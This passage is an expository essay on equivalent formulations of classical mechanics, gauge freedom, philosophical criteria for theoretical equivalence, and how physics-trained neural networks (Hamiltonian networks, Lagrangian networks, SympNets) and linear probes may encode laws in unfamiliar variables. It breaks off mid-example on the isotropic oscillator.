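# Equivalent formulations and unfamiliar but correct encodings of physical laws in neural networks

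## One physical system, several descriptions

Classical mechanics can be written in several ways. Newton's formulation uses forces. Joseph-Louis Lagrange's, from the eighteenth century, and William Rowan Hamilton's, from the 1830s, replace the forces with a single function built from energies, and differentiating that function gives the equations of motion. For a wide class of systems, all three give exactly the same motion, and physicists use whichever makes a problem easier. Richard Feynman wrote in *The Character of Physical Law*, as quoted by the site Today in Science History, that any good theorist knows "six or seven different theoretical representations for exactly the same physics".

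The usual training of a neural network on physical data does not steer it toward the textbook form of a law. If the network learns a correct law, it may store that law in variables that no physicist uses. The way a network's internal numbers store a state or a law is called an encoding. Someone searching the network for forces could mistake an unfamiliar encoding for the absence of a law. Telling the two apart takes some mechanics and some machine learning, and the example of a mass on a spring covers most of the mechanics.

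### A mass on a spring, written three ways

Take a body of mass 1 on a spring of stiffness 1, sliding along a line without friction. Let x be its displacement from the resting point and v = dx/dt its velocity. The spring pulls back with a force F = −x. Newton's second law equates force with mass times acceleration, so

dv/dt = −x.

The solution has to be a function whose second derivative is its own negative, and sines and cosines have that property. With x₀ and v₀ for the position and velocity at time zero, the motion is

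x(t) = x₀ cos t + v₀ sin t

v(t) = v₀ cos t − x₀ sin t.

A mass that starts at rest from x = 1 therefore follows x = cos t. It passes the centre at t = π/2, about 1.57, with velocity −1, and returns to its starting point at t = 2π.

Lagrange's formulation begins with the kinetic energy T = ½v² and the potential energy V = ½x², and takes their difference, the Lagrangian:

L = T − V = ½v² − ½x².

Fix a starting position and time and a final position and time, and consider every conceivable path between them. Integrating L over time along a path gives a number, the action. The path that the mass really takes is one where the action is stationary, which means that a tiny wiggle in the path leaves the action unchanged to first order. To see what this demands, add to x(t) a small wiggle εη(t) that vanishes at both ends. To first order the action changes by the integral of ε(v dη/dt − xη), and integration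 by parts turns this into the integral of −ε(dv/dt + x)η. That can vanish for every possible wiggle only if dv/dt + x = 0 at every moment. The same argument for a general L yields the Euler-Lagrange equation,

d/dt (∂L/∂v) = ∂L/∂x.

For the spring, ∂L/∂v is v and ∂L/∂x is −x, so the equation becomes dv/dt = −x. This is Newton's equation again, derived without using a force.

Hamilton's formulation trades the velocity for a momentum, p = ∂L/∂v, which for a body of unit mass simply equals v. It then uses the function H = pv − L. Substituting gives

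H = p² − (½p² − ½x²) = ½p² + ½x² = T + V,

the total energy. Hamilton's equations are

dx/dt = ∂H/∂p and dp/dt = −∂H/∂x,

which for the spring come to dx/dt = p and dp/dt = −x. Differentiating the equation for x once more and inserting the one for p gives an acceleration of −x, and so the same sines and cosines.

The equivalence of these formulations depends on certain conditions. Tang (2018), in *Two types of variational integrators and their equivalence*, states as a theorem that Lagrange's and Hamilton's equations are equivalent for Lagrangians where velocities and momenta correspond one to one. The spring meets this condition because p = v. Deriving Lagrange's equations from Newton's takes more assumptions. Butterfield (2005), in *On Symmetry and Conserved Quantities in Classical Mechanics*, gives a commonly used set of sufficient ones, including that the forces come from a potential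 energy that depends only on position. Friction violates this assumption because drag proportional to velocity has no such potential, and L = T − V leaves it out. For the frictionless spring, the three sets of equations have exactly the same solutions, but philosophers disagree about what more would make two formulations the same theory.

### State, phase space and flow

The mass's position and velocity are state variables, a set of quantities whose present values together determine the system's future. Position alone is not enough, because at x = 0 the mass may be moving left, moving right or standing still. Butterfield states that a system with n independent coordinates needs 2n starting values, so the spring, which has one coordinate, needs two.

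Phase space is the space of all states. For the spring it is a plane with x along one axis and p along the other, and every point of it is one possible condition of the mass. Hamilton's equations attach an arrow (p, −x) to each point, giving the direction and speed at which the state moves. Anyone who follows the arrows from the point (1, 0) goes clockwise round a circle. The flow is the rule that carries each state to the state a given time t later. Here it is

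(x, p) → (x cos t + p sin t, p cos t − x sin t),

a rotation of the whole plane through the angle t.

A differential equation describes change from instant to instant, whereas the flow covers a finite stretch of time in one step. The difference matters for machine learning, because training data usually consist of snapshots. Suppose a camera records the mass every 0.5 time units. To predict the next snapshot it is enough to rotate the state by 0.5 radians, which takes a few multiplications by cos 0.5 (about 0.878) and sin 0.5 (about 0.479). No force enters the calculation. Even the velocity is dispensable. Writing Δt for the time between snapshots and adding the positions one step ahead and one step back, the sine terms cancel, which leaves

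x(t + Δt) = 2 cos(Δt) x(t) − x(t − Δt).

This is exact for every motion of this spring. Two successive positions can thus serve as state variables, unless Δt is a whole number of half-periods. A device that multiplied the latest position by 1.755 and subtracted the one before would predict the spring's motion indefinitely, with no variable for force, velocity or energy. Yet a physicist who knew the time step and the mass could recover the stiffness from 1.755, provided the camera took more than two frames per cycle.

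### Other variables, and freedom that no measurement can remove

The circles in phase space suggest another pair of coordinates. Let E = ½x² + ½p² be the energy, which is half the squared radius of the circle, and let θ be the phase, the angle that the state has travelled clockwise from the positive x-axis. Then

x = √(2E) cos θ and p = −√(2E) sin θ,

and the law of motion becomes

dE/dt = 0 and dθ/dt = 1.

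In these variables, the energy E stays constant and the phase θ changes at a constant rate, so neither oscillates. The force can still be calculated as −√(2E) cos θ, and the original position and momentum can be recovered from E and θ. The one exception is the state of rest, E = 0, which has no phase. This particular change of variables is also a canonical transformation, which means it keeps the form of Hamilton's equations.

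Gauge freedom is the freedom to change a description without changing anything measurable. For example, we can add a constant c to the potential energy V. The force is minus the slope of V, so it doesn't change. The Lagrangian L drops by c and the Hamiltonian H rises by c, but every derivative in the equations of motion stays the same. Only differences in energy affect the motion, so "the energy is 3" has no meaning until someone chooses where zero is.

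Electromagnetism has a much larger freedom of this kind, the choice of a whole function (many physicists reserve the word "gauge" for such cases). The magnetic field B is the curl of a vector potential A, B = ∇ × A. Replacing A by A + ∇χ, where χ is any smooth function of position, leaves B the same at every point because the curl of a gradient is always zero. For example, a uniform field of strength B along the z-axis follows from either A = (0, Bx, 0) or A = (−By, 0, 0). These two potentials point in different directions almost everywhere, and they differ by the gradient of χ = Bxy. If χ also varies in time, a matching change in the electric potential keeps the electric field the same too. Rizzuti and Vasconcelos (2021), in *Classical gauge principle*, conclude that A itself has no physical interpretation. Only combinations that stay the same under this change, such as the field or the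 integral of A around a closed loop, can be observable.

A search for energy or phase in a network has a definite target because both are functions of the physical state. The vector potential A also depends on the choice of gauge, so a search for it has no definite target until the searcher picks one. A network that had learned magnetism correctly could encode a different A from the one in the searcher's textbook.

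### Looking inside a network

A neural network computes in layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, forms weighted sums of them, typically applies a fixed nonlinear function to the sums, and passes the resulting list to the next layer. The weights don't change after training, but the lists passed between layers, called activations, depend on the input. If a network represents the spring's state while it makes a prediction, that representation must be somewhere in the activations.

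Training a network on trajectories means having it predict how recorded or simulated motions continue, and repeatedly adjusting its weights to reduce the error between its predictions and the true values. In *How Do Transformers "Do" Physics?*, Kantamneni, Liu and Tegmark (2024) trained small transformers to predict a spring's next position and velocity from the previous ones. Transformers are networks that read a sequence and can draw on all its earlier entries at each step. The data were 5,000 simulated series of 65 time steps, with different frequencies, step lengths and starting states. The error was calculated only from positions and velocities, with no term that rewarded the network for computing a force or a Lagrangian.

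To find out what the activations contain, researchers train a probe, a small separate model that tries to read a chosen quantity from them. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, compared probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network, since they take readings without influencing it. Theirs sorted images into classes. For a physical quantity y the usual linear probe is a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant, with weights chosen to bring the probe's readings ŷ as close as possible to the true values. The score is

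R² = 1 − (sum of (y − ŷ)²) / (sum of (y − ȳ)²),

where ȳ is the average of y. R² is the share of the quantity's variance that the probe accounts for. A perfect reading scores 1, and a probe that does no better than always answering with the average scores 0.

Alain and Bengio's results suggest that a low R² from a linear probe doesn't mean the information is missing. In ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, the error of their probes fell from 99% at the input to 31% at the last block of layers. A layer can have no more information about the input than the layer that feeds it, so the later layers must have made information that was already in the pixels easier for a linear model to use.

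The spring is a more extreme example. If a network's activations contain x and p, a linear probe for the force, −x, scores R² = 1. Suppose another network stores E and θ instead, with θ running from 0 to 2π and all phases equally common at every energy. The force is then −√(2E) cos θ. The cosine averages to zero over a full cycle, so the force is uncorrelated with E. It is also uncorrelated with θ, because the cosine takes the same values in the second half of the cycle as in the first, in reverse order. The best linear probe therefore always predicts the average force, and its R² is exactly 0, even though both networks contain the complete state and could predict the motion perfectly.

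A correct calculation can also omit a quantity. Kantamneni and colleagues give an example from fitting a line y = wx, which is the same task as finding a spring's acceleration from its position. Suppose a spring of unknown stiffness has acceleration −6 at position 2, and we want its acceleration at position 4. We can divide −6 by 2 to get −3, which is minus the stiffness (for unit mass), and then multiply by 4. We can also just double −6, because 4 is twice 2. Both methods give −12, but the second never computes the stiffness.

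This problem arises in real networks. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on simulated planetary orbits until its predictions of position reached an R² above 0.9999. They then trained it further on a small sample of true forces to output the force on a planet, and its predictions were poor. This tested what the network could readily learn and was not a linear probe. The paper criticises standard probes because their results depend on how the state is represented. In the board game Othello, for example, probes give different results for the ordinary board and for a board recoded according to whose turn it is.

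In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) used linear probes on transformers trained to predict a planet's next position. When a transformer was given only the last two positions, the probes recovered the force with an R² of about 0.999. When it was given a hundred, the R² fell to about 0.9, although the predictions improved. They also note that any probe requires the researcher to know beforehand what to look for.

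Suppose a network predicts a physical system almost perfectly, but a probe for force fails on it. The network may be using many local rules that each fit one slice of the data, without encoding the law itself. It may also encode the full law in variables from which the force cannot be computed as a weighted sum. We would expect a low R² in either case.

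## When two formulations state the same law

A network that stores a spring's energy and phase has learned the right law only if the law written in those variables is the same as the law written in position and momentum. This looks obvious for the spring, since short formulas convert each pair of variables into the other. Philosophers have argued for about five decades over what makes two formulations the same theory in general, and their standards differ in strictness. Of the three discussed here, the weakest requires equal predictions, the next requires the theories' categories of models to be equivalent, and the strictest requires definitional equivalence, a strict form of intertranslatability. *Are General Relativity and Teleparallel Gravity Theoretically Equivalent?* (2024) gives the same order for the last two. The middle standard is discussed last because it is easiest to understand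 as a repair of the strictest one.

### Equal predictions

Newton's theory of gravity and general relativity predict slightly different orbits for Mercury, and astronomers can measure the difference, so the two cannot be the same theory. Weatherall (2018), in *Theoretical Equivalence in Physics*, reports that philosophers often consider equal predictions necessary for equivalence. Some, including Hans Reichenbach in 1938, also considered them sufficient. This second view is natural for anyone who regards a theory as only a tool for predicting measurements, because two such tools with the same output don't differ in any way that matters.

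Quantum mechanics is the usual counterexample. Particles always have definite positions in Bohmian mechanics but never do in the standard formulation. The two arguably predict the same results for every experiment, yet few philosophers count them as one theory, because they differ on the laws and on whether the world is deterministic. Comparing their predictions is also hard. Every measurement in Bohmian mechanics is ultimately a measurement of position, so one has to show that measurements of other quantities can be described as position measurements. Weatherall reports John Norton's argument that if no possible observation could distinguish two theories, they would be so closely related that we should probably either call them the same theory or drop one because it has superfluous structure.

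### Translating one theory into the other

Clark Glymour in 1970 and W. V. O. Quine in 1975 proposed something stronger. On their view two theories are equivalent if every claim in one can be turned systematically into a claim in the other, and back, without changing which claims are true. Glymour borrowed a precise version from logic, called definitional equivalence. (Quine's technical version had flaws, and according to later work that Weatherall cites, repairing it leads back to Glymour's.)

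A theory in this sense is a vocabulary plus a set of axioms. For example, one theory of ordering might have "less than" as its only term, and another might have only "less than or equal to". We can define "x ≤ y" in the first as "x < y or x = y", and "x < y" in the second as "x ≤ y and x ≠ y". If we add each definition to the axioms of the theory that lacked the term, both theories have the same vocabulary. If they then prove exactly the same sentences, the original two are definitionally equivalent.

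This test is hard to use in physics, because physicists rarely write theories as axioms in formal logic. It may also be too strict. Barrett points out in *Equivalent and Inequivalent Formulations of Classical Mechanics* (2019) that Euclidean geometry built from points and Euclidean geometry built from lines fail the test, although both are called Euclidean geometry. Glymour therefore also used a looser condition that needs no axioms: two theories are equivalent only if each model of one can be converted into a unique model of the other, and vice versa. A model here is a mathematical structure that satisfies the theory, such as a particular spacetime with its matter.

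Glymour applied this to gravity. Newton's theory has a second formulation with no gravitational force, in which bodies follow the straightest available paths through a curved spacetime. Every model of the usual theory converts into exactly one model of the curved version, with the same masses and trajectories. The reverse conversion is not unique, because several models of the usual theory correspond to one curved model. He concluded that the two formulations are inequivalent, even though they predict the same motions.

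To state the same law, two formulations must be convertible into each other, and the conversion must also preserve what the terms refer to, or at least what an observer would measure. The mathematics of a pollen grain jostled by a fluid, for example, also describes stock prices. We can replace "position" with "price" throughout and every theorem still holds, but the two theories make different claims about the world.

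### Translation up to gauge

In electromagnetism, many vector potentials A yield the same magnetic field B, so converting fields into potentials is not unique either. By Glymour's reasoning, the formulation with potentials would therefore count as a different theory from the one with fields, yet physicists switch between them freely. Weatherall argues that they can do so because they already treat potentials that differ by a gauge transformation as the same physical situation. He amended the condition so that converting a model into the other theory and back must return the original model or one that counts as equivalent to it.

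Category theory makes this exact. A category is a collection of objects with arrows between them, where arrows that meet end to end combine into further arrows. For a physical theory, the objects are its models and the arrows are the maps between models that preserve whatever structure matters. A functor translates the objects and arrows of one category into those of another and preserves the way arrows combine. It is an equivalence if an invertible arrow connects each object of the second category to the translation of some object of the first, and if the functor matches the arrows between any two objects of the first category one to one with the arrows between their translations. Two theories are categorically equivalent if such a functor exists between their categories and also preserves their empirical content.

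Whether the field and potential formulations of electromagnetism are equivalent depends on which transformations count as arrows. Suppose A and A′ are two potentials for the same field B. The field formulation has an identity arrow from B to itself, and equivalence requires a corresponding arrow from A to A′. There is one if gauge transformations count as arrows. Otherwise there is none, and the equivalence fails. The gravity example depends on the same choice. Several Newtonian models correspond to one curved model, and the two theories are equivalent if those Newtonian models are regarded as the same situation. If they are regarded as different situations, the theories are not equivalent, as Glymour concluded.

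Critics worry about this flexibility. One could take the category for a real theory and build a copy whose objects are bare points, with arrows chosen so that the two categories match, but the copy would hardly be a physical theory. For related reasons, Weatherall (2018), in *Why Not Categorical Equivalence?*, doubts that the arrows alone capture a theory's structure. Kevin Coffey holds that no formal criterion can settle whether two formulations are one theory, because the answer depends on how we interpret them.

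### The Legendre transformation

For mechanics, the translation to examine is the one that leads from L to H through p = ∂L/∂v and H = pv − L. A small change in x, v and p changes H by

dH = v dp + p dv − (∂L/∂x) dx − (∂L/∂v) dv.

The two dv terms cancel because p = ∂L/∂v. The remaining terms give ∂H/∂p = v and ∂H/∂x = −∂L/∂x. The Euler-Lagrange equation equates dp/dt with ∂L/∂x, so dp/dt = −∂H/∂x, and Hamilton's equations follow. Setting v = ∂H/∂p and L = pv − H recovers the Lagrangian.

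All this assumes that we can solve p = ∂L/∂v for v. Butterfield's local condition for this is that the matrix of second derivatives of L with respect to the velocities has a nonzero determinant. With a single velocity, this means ∂²L/∂v² ≠ 0. The spring's Lagrangian meets this condition because its second derivative is 1. Barrett requires hyperregularity, a stronger condition under which velocities and momenta correspond one to one everywhere and smoothly in both directions. The Lagrangian L = eᵛ, which describes a body moving at constant velocity, meets only Butterfield's condition. Its second derivative is never zero, but p = eᵛ is always positive, so no velocity corresponds to a negative momentum.

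The condition fails completely for Lagrangians that are linear in the velocities. Consider one with two coordinates, x and y:

L = y dx/dt − ½x² − ½y².

The Euler-Lagrange equations are dy/dt = −x and dx/dt = y, which are the spring's equations with y as the momentum. But the recipe gives the momenta p_x = y and p_y = 0, which don't depend on the velocities, so the velocities can't be recovered from them. The resulting phase space has four dimensions and two constraints, and the motion stays on the two-dimensional surface where both constraints hold. On that surface H is ½x² + ½y², and the state follows the familiar circle.

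This is still the same law, even though the Legendre transformation breaks down. Gitman and Tyutin, in *Symmetries of dynamically equivalent theories*, study a procedure that covers such cases. If the equations let us solve for some variables in terms of the rest, we can substitute the solution into the action and drop those variables. Here y = dx/dt, and substituting it gives ½(dx/dt)² − ½x², the spring's usual Lagrangian. Gitman and Tyutin prove that the original and reduced actions have the same symmetries, apart from trivial ones that don't change any actual motion.

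Other constrained systems have real gauge freedom. Let two bodies on a line have L = ½(v₁ − v₂)². Their momenta are always equal and opposite, which is a constraint. Adding the same function of time to both positions leaves L unchanged, so the equations determine how the separation evolves but not where the pair is. Most theories in particle physics are also gauge theories. Barrett conjectured that outside the hyperregular case, the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian forms are inequivalent by any reasonable standard. Bradley (2025) argues that the equivalence can be extended to gauge theories in a precise sense.

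Friction causes a different sort of trouble. Give the spring a drag proportional to velocity, so that dx/dt = v and dv/dt = −x − γv. If some H(x, v) generated this motion with v as the momentum, the rate of change of dx/dt with x plus the rate of change of dv/dt with v would be zero, because the mixed second derivatives of H cancel. For the damped spring the sum is −γ. So no Hamiltonian works in those variables. A Lagrangian that depends on time does work:

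L = e^(γt) (½v² − ½x²).

The Lagrangian for this system with friction has an invertible Legendre transformation, with p = e^(γt) v, which gives a Hamiltonian equal to the energy multiplied by e^(γt). The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations therefore remain equivalent in this example despite the friction. However, H is no longer the energy and p is no longer the ordinary momentum, so someone searching a network for H or p might look for the wrong quantity.

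### The dispute over mechanics

Even where the Legendre transformation is invertible, some philosophers deny that the two formulations are equivalent. Jill North argued in 2009 that the Hamiltonian form has less structure and is therefore more fundamental. In its general version, it needs only a phase space, a function H and a rule for measuring areas in that space (a symplectic form). The Lagrangian form also needs a fixed division of the state into positions and velocities. North's method, as Barrett quotes it, is to find the structure that a formulation requires and infer that the world has that structure. North (2019), in *Formulations of Classical Mechanics*, also questions whether Newton's version is equivalent to the other two, and suggests that the three may differ enough to be distinct theories.

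If we read structure off the mathematics so directly, we count one theory as several. Some physicists write general relativity with one plus sign and three minus signs in its measure of distance, and others reverse all four. Barrett notes that the structures of the two versions do not match, so by North's method they would be rival accounts of the world, even though they differ only by a convention. Barrett had already argued in *On the Structure of Classical Mechanics* (2013) that North's comparison was unsound.

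Curiel (2011), in *Classical Mechanics Is Lagrangian; It Is Not Hamiltonian*, agrees that the formulations are inequivalent but favours the Lagrangian one. He starts from a description of classical systems that is meant to be neutral, built from measurable quantities and all the ways a system can evolve as it interacts with its surroundings. He argues that the geometry of those evolutions is the geometry of the Euler-Lagrange equation, whereas the Hamiltonian structure has to be added separately. The spring partly illustrates this. The equation dx/dt = v holds whether the spring is pushed, damped or left alone, because forces act only on dv/dt. The Lagrangian form defines v as the rate of change of x, while in the Hamiltonian form the relation between p and the velocity depends on H.

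*Hamiltonian Privilege* reverses the argument. It derives mechanics from three physical conditions. Two are enough for the Hamiltonian form, but the Lagrangian form needs all three, so Lagrangian systems are a special case of Hamiltonian ones. Curiel starts from the kind of system that Newton's second law describes, and so has arguably accepted the special case already.

Barrett shows that, for hyperregular systems, whether Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics are equivalent depends on how the theories are set up. He first lets the arrows be changes of position coordinates, with the matching changes of velocity or momentum, that preserve L or H exactly. The two theories are then categorically equivalent. Next he adopts the more general Hamiltonian form that North had in mind, and the equivalence fails. His counterexample is in effect the spring. The quarter turn of phase space that sends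 (x, p) to (−p, x) preserves areas and energy, so it is an arrow on the Hamiltonian side. But it exchanges position with momentum, which no change of position coordinates can do.

The equivalence fails again in his last version, where the arrows need only preserve the equations of motion. That requirement seems sensible, since adding a constant to H doesn't change the motion. The equivalence fails because the Hamiltonian equations of motion determine H up to a constant, while the Lagrangian equations leave more freedom in L. For example, the Lagrangians v² and 2v² both describe a body moving at constant velocity, but their Hamiltonians, p²/4 and p²/8, give different motions in phase space for the same p.

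Barrett regards "it depends" as the best answer available, because "Hamiltonian mechanics" names several theories. A follower of Coffey would reply that the answer then depends entirely on the choice of arrows, which is a matter of interpretation that category theory cannot settle. That seems right, but it barely weakens Barrett's main point that anyone who claims two formulations state the same law has to say which differences they are ignoring.

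### What a formulation suggests next

Equivalent formulations can still be useful in different ways. In his Nobel lecture, which Barrett quotes, Feynman recommended that a physicist have "a wide range of physical viewpoints and mathematical expressions of the same theory", because theories with the same predictions can suggest different next theories to someone trying to go beyond them. For example, the two formulations of Newtonian gravity give the same trajectories, but only the curved version resembles general relativity.

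It makes sense to attribute this difference to the person using the law rather than to the law itself. If an invertible translation connects two formulations, any modification of one can be carried over to the other, so both have the same possible successors. The formulations differ in which successors look simple, and that depends on the user's notation, habits and skill. The exception is a translation that loses something, as Glymour thought the one in the gravity example did, because one formulation may then contain a claim that the other lacks.

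Two networks could encode the spring's law correctly, one in position and momentum and the other in energy and phase, yet one might learn a damped spring faster with further training. Vafa and colleagues' retrained transformer predicted forces poorly, which is evidence about its encoding but cannot by itself establish that the original law was absent.

### A standard for networks

Definitional equivalence in its logical form cannot be applied to a trained network, because the network has behaviour and activations but no stated axioms. Full categorical equivalence compares the whole collection of a theory's models, including the arrows (maps) between them, and a network's weights do not specify which changes of activation are the arrows. Equal predictions can be checked directly, and any standard should require them. They are not sufficient, because a test covers finitely many inputs and a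 patchwork of local rules might pass it.

Glymour's looser condition, with Weatherall's amendment, is the one that carries over to neural networks. The researcher looks for a translation from physical states to the activations the network produces for them, and back, that returns the original state up to gauge. Several activation patterns may stand for one state, much as several potentials stand for one field, and the researcher can count them as equivalent if they lead to the same predictions from then on. Advancing the state and then translating it must also give the same result as translating it first and then letting the network advance. For an invertible translation, mathematicians call this relation a conjugacy. The network's inputs and outputs tie the variables to measured quantities, which prevents the exchange of positions for prices.

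The spring stored as E and θ passes this test everywhere except at rest, even though a linear probe for the force fails on it. The researcher has to specify in advance which differences count as gauge and how complicated the translation may be, because an unrestricted translation could compute the physics itself.

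## Networks built on a Hamiltonian or a Lagrangian

A law is easier to look for in a network that can express it in only one formulation. Researchers published three such designs in 2019 and 2020. One allows only motions that follow from some Hamiltonian, another allows only motions that follow from some Lagrangian, and SympNets allow only flows that preserve area in phase space. In MASS, the network in *Do Two AI Scientists Agree?* (2025), training can select among formulations instead. Even when the designer fixes the formulation, the data may not determine the learned function, because two networks of the same design can predict exactly the same motion and still learn different energy functions.

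### Hamiltonian networks

An ordinary network for the spring would take x and p as inputs and output dx/dt and dp/dt. The design that Greydanus, Dzamba and Yosinski (2019) proposed in *Hamiltonian Neural Networks* takes the same inputs but outputs a single number, H(x, p). Standard software can differentiate a network's output with respect to its inputs, and the predictions come from those slopes through Hamilton's equations. Training reduces the loss

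‖∂H/∂p − dx/dt‖ + ‖∂H/∂x + dp/dt‖,

where dx/dt and dp/dt come from the data. The data never include a value of the energy. To predict a whole trajectory, a numerical integrator follows the arrows (∂H/∂p, −∂H/∂x) from the starting point.

Along any such trajectory,

dH/dt = (∂H/∂x)(∂H/∂p) + (∂H/∂p)(−∂H/∂x) = 0.

The network conserves its own H for every setting of the weights, including the random ones before training, because the designer imposed this conservation. Training only finds which H fits the data.

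Greydanus and colleagues trained the network on 25 noisy trajectories of a spring, each with 30 observations, and compared it with a baseline of similar size that output the derivatives directly. The two predicted derivatives about equally well on test data, with losses of 0.036 and 0.037. When the predictions were run forward in time, the mean squared error in the total energy was 0.00038 for the Hamiltonian network and 0.17 for the baseline, whose orbits spiralled instead of closing.

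Another test used recordings of a real pendulum, which loses a little energy to friction. The Hamiltonian network roughly conserved energy anyway. Its test loss was higher than the baseline's (0.0060 against 0.0022), but its energy error was much smaller (0.014 against 0.39). The imposed form was slightly wrong for this system, and training could not correct it.

In a final experiment, the variables had to be learned from images of a simulated pendulum. The input was two successive frames at a time, so that velocity could be inferred. An encoder compressed each pair of frames to two numbers, which a Hamiltonian network treated as position and momentum. An extra loss term trained the encoder to make the second number behave like the rate of change of the first. The energy error was about 60 times smaller than the baseline's.

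### Lagrangian networks

Hamilton's equations have their simple form only in canonical coordinates, where the momentum is p = ∂L/∂v. This momentum need not be mass times velocity, so it is often unknown even when the velocities can be measured. A Lagrangian network avoids the problem because it takes positions and velocities as input and outputs a single number, L(x, v).

To get predictions from L, Cranmer, Greydanus and colleagues (2020), in *Lagrangian Neural Networks*, start from the Euler-Lagrange equation, d/dt (∂L/∂v) = ∂L/∂x. The slope ∂L/∂v depends on both x and v, so its rate of change has two parts. With a for the acceleration, the chain rule gives

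(∂²L/∂v²) a + (∂²L/∂x∂v) v = ∂L/∂x,

and solving for a gives

a = (∂²L/∂v²)⁻¹ [∂L/∂x − (∂²L/∂x∂v) v].

For the spring, ∂²L/∂v² is 1, the mixed derivative is 0 and ∂L/∂x is −x, so a = −x. With several coordinates, the second derivatives are matrices and the exponent −1 means a matrix inverse, which takes time that grows with the cube of the number of coordinates to compute. ReLU, a common nonlinearity made of two straight pieces, doesn't work in this formula because its second derivative is zero, so Cranmer and colleagues used a smooth nonlinearity.

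In a Lagrangian network, the designer imposes the Euler-Lagrange equation, and training finds a Lagrangian L that yields accelerations matching the data. When trained on accelerations from 600,000 random starting states of a double pendulum, the Lagrangian network and an ordinary baseline reached almost the same loss. But over 100 time steps, the baseline's total energy was off by an average of 8% of the maximum potential energy, compared with 0.4% for the Lagrangian network.

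Another test used a fast particle whose momentum is not proportional to its velocity. A Hamiltonian network failed when given position and velocity but succeeded when given the canonical momentum, and the Lagrangian network succeeded with position and velocity alone. (Cranmer and colleagues call this particle relativistic, but their Lagrangian contains (1 − v²)^(−1/2) where special relativity has −√(1 − v²). The comparison doesn't depend on this, since the momentum isn't proportional to the velocity in either case.)

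Some systems have no Lagrangian. A set of equations must satisfy the Helmholtz conditions, named after Hermann von Helmholtz, to come from one. *Lagrangian neural ODEs* (2025) is about measuring whether a Lagrangian exists, using metrics also named after him.

### SympNets

Hamiltonian and Lagrangian networks learn a differential equation and need an integrator to make predictions. In *SympNets*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2020) instead train a network to map one snapshot of the system directly to the next. For any Hamiltonian system this map, called the flow, is symplectic, which for one position and one momentum means that it preserves area in phase space. A SympNet is symplectic whatever its weights are.

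It gets this property from its building blocks. One kind of block changes the momentum by an amount that depends only on the position, and another changes the position by an amount that depends only on the momentum:

(x, p) → (x, p + f(x)) and (x, p) → (x + g(p), p).

Each block slides parallel lines of the plane along themselves by different amounts, like cards in a deck pushed sideways. This changes shapes but preserves areas, so any sequence of blocks also preserves areas. With several coordinates, f and g must also each be the gradient of some function.

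The spring needs three blocks. Its flow over a time t is a rotation of the plane, and the following steps reproduce it exactly:

1. add tan(t/2) · p to x
2. subtract sin(t) · x from p
3. add tan(t/2) · p to x again.

For snapshots 0.5 time units apart, the coefficients are 0.255, 0.479 and 0.255. If the system starts at x = 1 and p = 0, step 1 changes nothing, step 2 makes p = −0.479 and step 3 makes x = 0.878. These are the correct values, −sin 0.5 and cos 0.5.

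Jin and colleagues prove that with suitable nonlinear functions, such as the sigmoid, SympNets can approximate any symplectic map as closely as desired. In one experiment they trained on 40 steps along a single pendulum trajectory, less than a full period, and predicted the next 100. The best SympNet had 14 adjustable parameters and a typical squared error of about 5 × 10⁻⁸, compared with about 0.025 for a Hamiltonian network with about 2,000 parameters. When the snapshots were nearly half a period apart, the SympNet still worked but the Hamiltonian network failed. The training estimated derivatives from one snapshot to the next, which is very inaccurate over such a long step, so this failure isn't evidence against the Hamiltonian form.

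*Symplectic Neural Networks Based on Dynamical Systems* (Tapley, 2024) presents a later version that can exactly represent the flow of any quadratic Hamiltonian, such as the spring's. Tapley reports that it is often several orders of magnitude more accurate than existing architectures, and shows how to extract a formula for H from a trained network when H is a polynomial.

However, a flow over one time step doesn't determine H. A rotation by 0.5 radians gives the same result as a rotation by 0.5 + 2π radians. So if the snapshots are 0.5 time units apart, the spring's H and a Hamiltonian 1 + 4π (about 13.6) times as large produce identical data. Jin and colleagues point out that their pendulum problem is also ill-posed, because more than one set of Hamilton's equations might fit the 40 steps.

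### How much freedom H and L have

When a Hamiltonian network is trained on true positions, momenta and their time derivatives, the loss determines every partial derivative of H, so H can vary only by an additive constant. Indeed, Greydanus and colleagues' network conserved a quantity that differed from the total energy by a constant.

More encodings are correct when the network also learns its coordinates. Suppose an encoder outputs X = 2x and P = 2p for the spring. Hamilton's equations hold in these variables with H = ½X² + ½P², which is four times the usual energy. Canonical transformations give other correct encodings. *Forecasting Hamiltonian dynamics without canonical coordinates* (2020) puts an ordinary network in front of a Hamiltonian one, so training chooses the coordinates.

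A more general design makes the form of Hamilton's equations adjustable. In *A Lyapunov stability proof and a port-Hamiltonian physics-informed neural network* (2025), the state changes at the rate J∇H, where ∇H is the list of slopes of H. The matrix J usually just swaps the slopes and reverses one sign, but a second network may learn it as a function of the state. In that case, replacing H by H² and J by J/(2H) leaves J∇H unchanged wherever H isn't zero. The learned H could therefore be the square of the energy, or almost any other smoothly increasing function of it.

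Lagrangians are ambiguous even in fixed coordinates. Offen (2025), in *Machine learning of continuous and discrete variational ODEs*, calls two Lagrangians equivalent if

L̃ = ρL + dF/dt + c,

where ρ is any nonzero number, c is a constant and F is a function of position. The term dF/dt contributes F(end) − F(start) to the action. Every path between the same two endpoints gets the same contribution, so it can't affect which path is stationary. For the spring, F = ½x² adds xv to the Lagrangian. The momentum ∂L̃/∂v becomes v + x, while the acceleration is still −x and the energy is still ½v² + ½x². In general, Offen shows, the momentum becomes ρp + ∇F and the energy becomes ρE − c. The scale of the energy is therefore as much a convention as its zero point, and since ρ may be negative, so is its sign.

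### The same motion with a different energy

Some pairs of Lagrangians give the same motions without being equivalent in this sense. Offen calls them alternative Lagrangians. A clear example is a body on a plane that springs pull toward the centre equally in all directions, known as the isotropic oscillator. Writing ẋ and ẏ for the velocities and ẍ and ÿ for the accelerations, its textbook Lagrangian is

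L = ½(ẋ² + ẏ²) − ½(x² + y²),

which gives ẍ = −x and ÿ = −y. Now take

L′ = ẋẏ − xy.

Differentiating the Lagrangian with respect to ẋ gives ẏ, and differentiating it with respect to x gives −y. The Euler-Lagrange equation for x is therefore ÿ = −y. By the same steps, the equation for y is ẍ = −x. Each variable's equation governs the other variable, but together the two equations describe the same motions as before.

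The conserved energy is again pv − L, now with one product pv for each coordinate. For L and L′ this gives

E = ½(ẋ² + ẏ²) + ½(x² + y²) and E′ = ẋẏ + xy.

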